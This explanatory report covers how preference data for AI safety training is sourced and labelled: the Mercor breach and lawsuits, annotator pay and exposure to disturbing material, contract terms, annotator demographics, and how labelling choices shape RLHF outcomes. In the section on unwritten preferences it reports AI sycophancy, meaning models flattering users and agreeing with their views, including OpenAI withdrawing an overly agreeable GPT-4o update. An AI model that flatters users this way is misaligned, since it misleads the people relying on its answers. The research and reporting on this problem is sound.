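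After Mercor's data breach, Meta paused all its work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic made no public comment. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reports that annotators on Meta's projects couldn't log hours during the pause.

Reporting the results of its investigation on 25 June, Mercor (2026) called the effect on customers "very limited" and claimed that all frontier labs had since increased their work with it. That would mean Meta had returned, if Mercor counts Meta among those labs. The claim is Mercor's own, and the company was in talks to raise $500 million around that time. The trade publication Teiss read the same announcement as an admission that client data had been compromised (*AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). Both descriptions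 could be accurate, because exposing a short document about a model's known faults can matter more than exposing a terabyte of video.

Mercor also said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. The first class action referred to more than 40,000 people. Forty thousand is 0.8% of five million, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict either.

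That suit, filed on 1 April, accused Mercor of inadequate security. By 23 April there were at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some also alleged that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained models on recorded job interviews. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputed these "speculative claims". A further proposed class action, described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*, relies on an Illinois law about AI-analysed video interviews and also names LiteLLM and a company called Delve. The claims in all these suits were unproven at the time of the reports, none of which mentions a ruling or a settlement.

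Two older cases also matter to developers. The website compliancehub.wiki, a weaker source that lists court filings, describes an October 2025 suit that accuses both Mercor and OpenAI of wrongly treating AI trainers as independent contractors. If courts accept that argument, a developer could be liable for how its vendor employs people. A month earlier, Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a Scale employee stole documents while Mercor was recruiting him. Staff who move between vendors can therefore take a developer's instructions with them.

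### Exposure on crowd platforms and in public data

A developer that recruits through an open platform avoids giving everything to one company, but it shows its tasks to people it knows much less about. Anyone who accepts a task can copy the prompt and the instructions. The developer can hide its name and give each worker only a small part of the set, so that no worker sees the pattern of faults. Splitting the material works better for preference pairs than for long labelling instructions, which every annotator needs in full.

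A developer who uses public data reveals nothing while collecting it, but anyone who knows which dataset the developer used can look for harmful requests that it covers poorly. A common compromise would be to use public data for familiar harms and commission data only for weaknesses found in testing.

EU law requires some disclosure wherever the data comes from. Under the AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so the summary must cover commissioned demonstrations and preference pairs. Developers have to name large public datasets, but they can describe private datasets in general terms if the public doesn't already know of them. They don't have to publish their labelling instructions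 or individual examples. A company that only fine-tunes another developer's model may not have to publish a summary, and if it does, the summary only has to cover the data it added.

### Pay, time and disturbing material

The union survey, which the researchers supplemented with 15 long interviews, is the broadest evidence here on working conditions. With 160 respondents, sampling error alone would be about 8 percentage points either way on a question that splits people evenly. Workers with grievances may also have been more likely to respond. The survey's figures therefore describe a substantial group of workers but may not reflect the average worker.

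AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week at $15, or $435. Someone who also waited eight hours without pay would effectively earn $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

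Workers repeatedly report short time limits and poor training. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for, and more than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Alba (2023) reported similar problems earlier in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, after interviewing six Google contract workers and seeing documents with deadlines as short as three minutes. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and they judged answers about medication doses and state laws without any expertise in them.

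Higher-paid work can be just as unstable. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over, while tripling the number of people on the project. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks. Another annotator worked for two years on a team of 30 at Yandex, the Russian technology company, until the whole team learned by email that the project had ended. Two accounts can't establish how common this is, but The Star's payment figures suggest that irregular work is common. Four million dollars a day among 30,000 contractors averages $133 each, enough for only about eight hours of work a week at $111 an hour.

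Safety work adds another kind of harm because workers have to read content that the model should never produce. The workers who spoke to Alba had encountered war footage, hate speech and images of child sexual abuse while assessing Google's products. Some Accenture staff on the Bard project were temporarily reassigned to obscene and graphic prompts. That work ended abruptly for the US team after one of them complained to human resources. Earlier in 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers paid about $2 an hour had helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

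The example team can estimate how often its annotators would see unsafe answers. At least one answer was unsafe in 53% of Meta's safety pairs. At that rate, 60,000 judgements would expose annotators to unsafe answers about 32,000 times. Each of thirty annotators would see more than 1,000 in about 170 hours of work. Asking for a third vote only when the first two differ would cut this exposure by a fifth.

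In response to the 2023 complaints, Google said it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers decide the workers' pay, hours and tasks. It also disputed that software automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets. But a supplier can't easily allow ten minutes for a task if the client's price covers three, so a client influences working conditions even when it isn't the employer. Bianet reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about contractor status, unpaid waiting, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing content, though the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

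### Do bad conditions produce bad labels?

The evidence that these conditions harm workers is fairly good. Unpaid hours directly reduce income, and the survey, the interviews and the lawsuits describe similar problems at different companies. The evidence that they also harm data quality is much weaker, because it consists mainly of workers' beliefs. An Appen employee who rated answers for Google warned Congress in 2023 that the pace could make Bard a "dangerous" product. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also conclude that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems. Neither compared label error rates under better and worse conditions.

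Google replied that some of the worried raters may have been judging tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that ratings don't directly change its models' output. That answer is reasonable for some tasks. Three minutes may be enough to judge whether a reply sounds condescending, but it is hardly enough to check a dose of blood-pressure medicine. Google's guidelines also told raters that they didn't need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness, so even with more time they might not have caught many factual errors.

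Cutting the example team's time limit from five minutes to three would save up to $62,000 on the pairs at $31 an hour. Before making the cut, the team could test whether it lowers accuracy by randomly assigning annotators to one limit or the other, paying both groups the same hourly rate, and comparing their accuracy on gold items. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, the team would need about 700 gold answers from each group, spread over many annotators and including difficult items.

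Even if the test found no effect on the reward model, the team would have reason to pay annotators for waiting time and limit exposure, because their income and health matter too.

### Terms to put in the contract

The developer should have a right to every individual label, not only the majority vote, along with a stable code for the annotator and the time spent. The developer needs these records for its own checks, and the times would show whether all the annotators have started to rush. The vendor can withhold annotators' names and identity documents.

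The vendor should also give the developer a list of its subcontractors and ask before adding one. Google's raters, some of them in Manila, worked for Appen and Accenture, and none who spoke to Alba had heard from Google directly about their AI work. The list should include the main software that handles the developer's data, though even a complete list wouldn't have stopped the attack on LiteLLM.

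Audit rights should cover security and pay, and let the developer speak to annotators without a manager present. A security certificate is a poor substitute for an audit. One of the Mercor lawsuits alleges that LiteLLM obtained its security certificates through Delve, and that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. Developers can ask for the full audit report behind a certificate and contact the auditor themselves.

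A pay floor needs to cover all the time the project requires, including screening, training and waiting. Otherwise a vendor can pay $20 an hour for tasks and nothing for the time spent looking for them. Raising pay from $15 to $20 would cost the example team $35,000 over 7,000 hours, before markup. The contract can also require two weeks' notice, or two weeks' pay, when a project closes early, and it should give workers the right to appeal a ban. Dagens PS mentions a worker who lost $3,000 in unpaid earnings after being accused of cheating, which the worker denies.

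Before annotators agree to work with disturbing material, they should know what they will see. They should also be able to skip an item or leave the task without losing pay. The vendor can cap the number of disturbing items per day, mix them with harmless ones, and provide professional counselling during paid hours. A hotline number is not enough, but it was all that most of Google's contract staff had in 2023.

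Deletion terms should set a deadline, perhaps 30 days after delivery, and apply to subcontractors and backups. They should also cover annotators' interview recordings and screenshots, which the vendor rarely needs once the work is finished and any pay disputes are settled. Sending the vendor less data helps even more, because deletion can't undo the theft of a copy.

A second vendor keeps the work going if the first has a breach or is bought by a competitor. The team might give one vendor 80% of the pairs and the other 20%. Giving both the same instructions and gold items would also show whether one vendor's labels are better. However, the team would pay for screening and training twice, and a second company would learn about the model's faults. The two vendors may also share annotators and software, so the team should compare their lists of subcontractors before relying on one to replace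 the other.

A small customer won't get all of this from a vendor whose revenue comes mainly from the largest AI companies. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from foundation model developers. The example team would do better to insist on individual labels, the pay floor and deletion, and to reject a vendor that refuses them.

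## Testing whose values the model has learned

Thirty people could label all of the example team's preference pairs. If a different thirty would have chosen differently, some of the model's behaviour depends on who did the labelling. The labelling instructions settle some choices in advance, and screening annotators for agreement with the developer's staff reduces the differences between them, but the annotators decide the rest. A team that has kept each annotator's labels can find out how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

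### Who did the work

Developers have published only short descriptions of their annotators.

| Project | Annotators | What the developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, of whom 19 answered a survey | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; three-quarters under 35 |
| LaMDA | US crowd workers | Disproportionately aged 25 to 34 |
| Anthropic's 2022 project | US crowd workers | 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or younger |
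| OpenAssistant | Volunteers around the world | 89% male; median age 26 |

The InstructGPT percentages correspond to about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans, and they leave out half the team. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) adds that about 90% of the InstructGPT respondents and over 70% of Anthropic's workers had a university degree. The two groups came largely from different continents, but both were probably better educated than the general population. The OpenAssistant figures come from *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023). Anyone in the world could join that project, and most who did were young men.

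Chalkidis read the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Nearly all the detail about annotators came from the earliest papers. He found no new details from OpenAI after InstructGPT. In 2023, Meta described how it tested annotators for Llama 2, but gave neither their number nor their backgrounds. Anthropic later mentioned that it works with several data platforms, and Google said that it considers gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects. He found no information on how annotators were hired or trained for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

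*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) summarises his finding as a near-total halt in reporting after 2022. That is slightly too strong, given Meta's account of its tests, but it is right about annotators' backgrounds. The lack of reporting doesn't prove that annotators have become less varied, since companies may collect this information and keep it private, but it does mean that outsiders can't check.

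Academic papers, by contrast, have begun to report more about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers gave the total number of annotators for 49.5% of annotation tasks in 2018–2021 and for 68.4% in 2022–2025. The share of tasks with no information about recruitment fell from 13.1% to 8.3%.

### How much ratings differ between groups

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to study disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each.

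With 123 ratings of a conversation, a researcher can estimate to within about 9 percentage points the share of people who consider it unsafe. The sample is much too small to compare narrower groups, because dividing 123 people by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups leaves about four in each combination. DICES contains only ratings, so it can't show whether a model trained by one group would behave differently from a model trained by another.

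PRISM, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), has a broader sample of 1,500 people from 75 countries. They held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. The ranking of the models differed between regions, but this may be because participants chose their own topics and people in different regions asked about different things. The conversations were also mostly in English, which leaves out many people whose values might differ most.

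In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) controlled for topic by showing every rater answers from the same set of 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training so that raters would see some bad ones.

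Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The differences are smaller than they sound because the percentages come from a statistical model that works in odds, so "18% less toxic" most likely means 18% lower odds of a higher toxicity rating. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

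The toxicity ratings, the closest of the five to a safety label, did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity. A team that labels only obvious harms might therefore find smaller differences between groups than one that also labels tone and sensitivity.

### What happens when one group trains the model

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The mix of annotators therefore had a small effect on the models.

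How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. They trained models on five versions of the toxicity data and compared each with the original model.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

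The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority is 0.084, more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. Part of this may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but at most one majority rating for each of the 1,761 answers. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of answers, so keeping only those would leave roughly 260 for training.

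The amount of data can't be the full explanation, because averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average preserves some of a minority's objection. If two people rate an answer 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

The result for emotional awareness is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the two groups apparently had different standards. A model trained to one group's standard may score badly only because GPT-4o-mini applies the other's. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but the remaining disagreements could easily account for a gap of 0.046.

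There is some evidence that model judges agree with some groups of people more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open-weight models with those of 971 people on the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts. The models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. The study did not test GPT-4o-mini, but it cites earlier work in which two proprietary models' ratings were furthest from those of Black annotators. If a team uses a model to test whose values its assistant has learned, the result may therefore depend on the judge's own values.

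### Why group membership predicts so little

People in the same group still disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. Alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. Women would agree more closely with one another if gender explained most of the disagreement.

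Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that reached a similar conclusion, finding that a person's earlier ratings or stated values predicted their individual ratings better than demographic labels did. A team recruiting ten raters could therefore learn more from a short questionnaire about values than from age and gender alone. It should still recruit across groups, since some people will recognise a slur or a threat that others have never heard.

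Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether a model can rate answers as a member of a missing group would, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people from that group. They added a profile to the prompt, such as a gender or a combination of race and education. With instruction-tuned models, profiles of majority groups tended to bring ratings closer to those of the people described, while profiles of minority groups tended to move them further away. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. Models seem to be worst at imitating the groups most often missing from annotation pools, so the team has to recruit people from those groups.

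### When the candidate answers are too alike

Even a balanced group of annotators can't express a preference if none of the answers satisfies it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the annotators' choices won't reveal this difference.

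To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that the researchers had prepared to express different positions on two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

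People's answers varied widely in every country, but 21 language models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers. In English, only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range of the models' answers. Four answers sampled from a model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one security-minded answer 30% of the time.

This weakens even a dataset with participants as varied as PRISM's. When Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models these four kinds of values using PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, standard training methods worked poorly. The researchers had much more success after asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". That raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer to 53%. These percentages are approximate because a GPT-4o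 judge classified the answers, and it was 80–91% accurate on examples that the researchers had labelled.

Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, or about 65 each. Annotators chose the answers they personally preferred and explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same item. The dataset is a good source for questions of taste and opinion, but the annotators weren't applying a safety policy, and a team shouldn't treat their majority preferences as one.

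The example team can use the same idea when it generates its pairs. It will learn almost nothing about its annotators from two polite refusals of the sedative request that differ by a few words. It should include a brief refusal, a sympathetic answer with practical advice, and perhaps an answer that explains the law.

### How 60% of annotators become 98% of answers

Suppose 100 annotators compare two harmless answers for the user with the barking dog. Answer A recommends a friendly talk with the neighbour, and answer B recommends a formal complaint. No rule decides between them, and 60 annotators prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted score gap is

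ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405.

Reinforcement learning then weighs this gap against the penalty β for drifting away from the original model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, restate the standard solution for a fully trained model. For two answers, it comes to

new odds of A = original odds of A × e^(gap / β).

If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time.

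| Annotators who prefer A | Score gap | Share of A with β = 1 | Share of A with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |

If 20 of the 100 annotators had preferred B instead of A, the model would give answer A 2% of the time instead of 98%. A 60–40 split can easily arise by chance. If the public were evenly divided and a developer hired 40 people at random, there would be a 27% chance that at least 60% of them favoured the same answer.

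Real training usually stops before it reaches this limit, and a reward model also learns from similar prompts, so the shift on any one pair may be smaller. But a low penalty always pushes in this direction, turning a modest preference among annotators into near-uniform behavior in the model.

Majority votes exaggerate the preference further. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair like this one, A wins the majority about 65% of the time instead of 60%. The gap rises to 0.61, and the trained model gives A 99.8% of the time. If all 100 annotators vote on every such pair, A always wins and the final labels don't show that 40 people disagreed.

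Individual labels preserve the 60–40 split in the data, but ordinary training on them with a low β still turns it into 98–2. Their main advantage is that the developer can later find the disagreement between annotators and decide how to handle it. Much of that disagreement is real. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed less than a quarter of those cases purely to annotation error. They recommend that developers publish every annotator's label, as HelpSteer2 now does.

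Separate models for different groups only help if people within each group mostly agree. Suppose half of the annotators live in towns, where 80% prefer the friendly talk, and half live in the country, where 40% do. The overall split is still 60–40. A model trained on the country group's labels will recommend the complaint 98% of the time, even though 40% of that group prefer the talk. This would happen often, because people within demographic groups disagree so much.

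Developers can also train a model to match the whole spread of opinion. A model that matched the annotators in the example would recommend the friendly talk 60% of the time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this with data on how people's values are distributed on each question. It also describes an earlier method in which several models simulate different communities and another model combines their answers.

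Matching the spread of opinion suits questions with several acceptable answers, but it would be a bad way to apply a safety rule. If 10% of annotators would accept an answer that names a sedative and a dose, the model shouldn't give that answer one time in ten. For the choice between a talk and a complaint, it may be simplest to mention both in one answer and let the user choose.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

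Annotators also reward qualities their instructions don't mention. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that, other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

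Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited this behaviour.

Hiring a more varied group of annotators may not solve this problem, because people who disagree about politics may all like to hear that they are right. Ferrara and colleagues try to correct for such preferences during training. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and gives each annotator k a bias θ_k towards answers that have it. The chance that the annotator prefers answer a to answer b becomes

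P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) + θ_k (d_a − d_b) ),

where d is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. If two answers are equally good, an annotator with a bias of 0.85 will choose the long one about 70% of the time. During training, a long answer that wins teaches the model less than usual, because the annotator's bias explains part of the win. A short answer that wins teaches it more.

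The researchers first tested the method on simulated annotators with known biases towards certain kinds of names signed on the answers. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the probability of a favoured kind of name from about 0.5 to 0.96, and the corrected method removed 81–95% of that shift. They also tested it on 30,847 real judgements by 227 annotators from MultiPref. Ordinary training on these judgements made answers longer, and the correction removed about half of the increase without lowering measured quality.

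The method can't detect a bias that everyone shares. Suppose that answer A in the 60–40 example is much longer than answer B. The votes could equally mean that A is better by 0.405 and nobody cares about length, or that the answers are equally good and everyone has a bias of 0.405 towards length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes show only how annotators' biases differ, never the average bias. So the developer has to decide how often the trained model should show the attribute, either by keeping the original model's rate or by setting a target.

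A team also has to name the attribute it wants to correct for in advance. When the researchers corrected for only one of two planted biases, the other remained in the model, as did part of the first. Agreement and confidence are harder to count than length, so a team would need to label them before correcting for them. It could write pairs of equally accurate answers, one blunt and one confident, and see which its annotators choose.

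In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) try to estimate which values a dataset contains. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and searched six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Community Alignment, for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a value better than the other. For 17 of the values, they found too few pairs to build a training set of 4,000. A developer who relies on public pairs may therefore be barely training on some of its intended values.

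Liu and colleagues then trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on the others. The descriptions of the values barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual changes. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values raised the correlation to 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also mention earlier evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A team that adds pairs to make its assistant kinder should retest the assistant's honesty afterwards.

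*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares models with individual annotators on content-moderation labels. One of its measures, simple enough for any team to use, is the share of items on which the model chooses a label that no annotator chose. In tests of four fairly small models, the larger ones were more confident about such labels, so a model's confidence is a poor reason to trust its label over those of all the annotators. The measure needs several labels per item and works best on rating scales. On a preference pair, it can detect a disagreement only when all the annotators chose the same answer.

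### Testing with people who supplied no training data

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) warns about judging a model with the annotators who trained it. In this OpenAI summarization project, the annotators who had taught the model to copy whole sentences also judged the results. Annotators with different habits might have objected to the copying immediately.

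OpenAI's second, untested group of InstructGPT annotators had supplied no training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that these held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. The held-out annotators also agreed with one another more often than the training annotators did (77.3%, against 72.6%), but this rate doesn't measure their agreement with the model.

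OpenAI also divided its training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the excluded group with 69.6%. This small drop suggests that the models had learned more than individual annotators' quirks. But the held-out annotators came from the same vendors as the others, so neither test would have detected anything the vendors' recruits had in common.

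The example team could run a stricter test in five steps.

1. **Keep the individual labels.** The team stores each label with the annotator's code and that person's answers to a few optional questions about background and values. It also assigns pairs at random, so that one group doesn't receive all the difficult subjects.
2. **Measure the effect of chance.** It divides the annotators randomly into two halves, trains a reward model on each half's labels, and counts how often the two models prefer the same answer on 500 new pairs. It repeats this perhaps 20 times.
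3. **Divide the annotators by something that might matter.** This could be country, vendor, or their answers on values. If the random halves produce models that agree on 85% of pairs, and a division by country produces 84%, country has made no visible difference. If the figure falls to 75%, the team should read the pairs on which the two models disagree.
4. **Ask outsiders.** The team recruits people through a different vendor or platform, and includes groups that its annotators lacked. They judge the finished assistant's answers against those of the SFT model without knowing which is which, and without seeing the labelling instructions.
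5. **Report each group separately.** An average preference of 70% could mean 70% in every group, or 80% in a large group and 30% in one a quarter of its size.

Comparisons between groups need many people, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If 30 training annotators are split evenly between two countries, each group has only 15 people, and a couple of unusual ones could produce an apparent difference between the countries. Two hundred outsiders judging 50 pairs each would give 10,000 judgements. At five minutes per judgement and $31 an hour, this would cost about $26,000, or 12% of the example project's total pay at the same hourly rate.

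The team should add prompts that test unwritten preferences. It can ask the same factual question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and check whether the assistant's answer changes to match. It can also compare the average length of answers before and after training. If it uses model-written data, it should repeat these checks on the model that wrote the data, since traits can pass from one model to another.

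When outsiders disagree with the training annotators, the team has to decide what kind of disagreement it is. If the outsiders object to a refusal that the safety policy requires, the team might keep the rule but explain the refusal better. If they find an answer condescending and the policy doesn't cover tone, the instructions probably need another example. If they are split between the friendly talk and the formal complaint, the team can add demonstrations that offer both.
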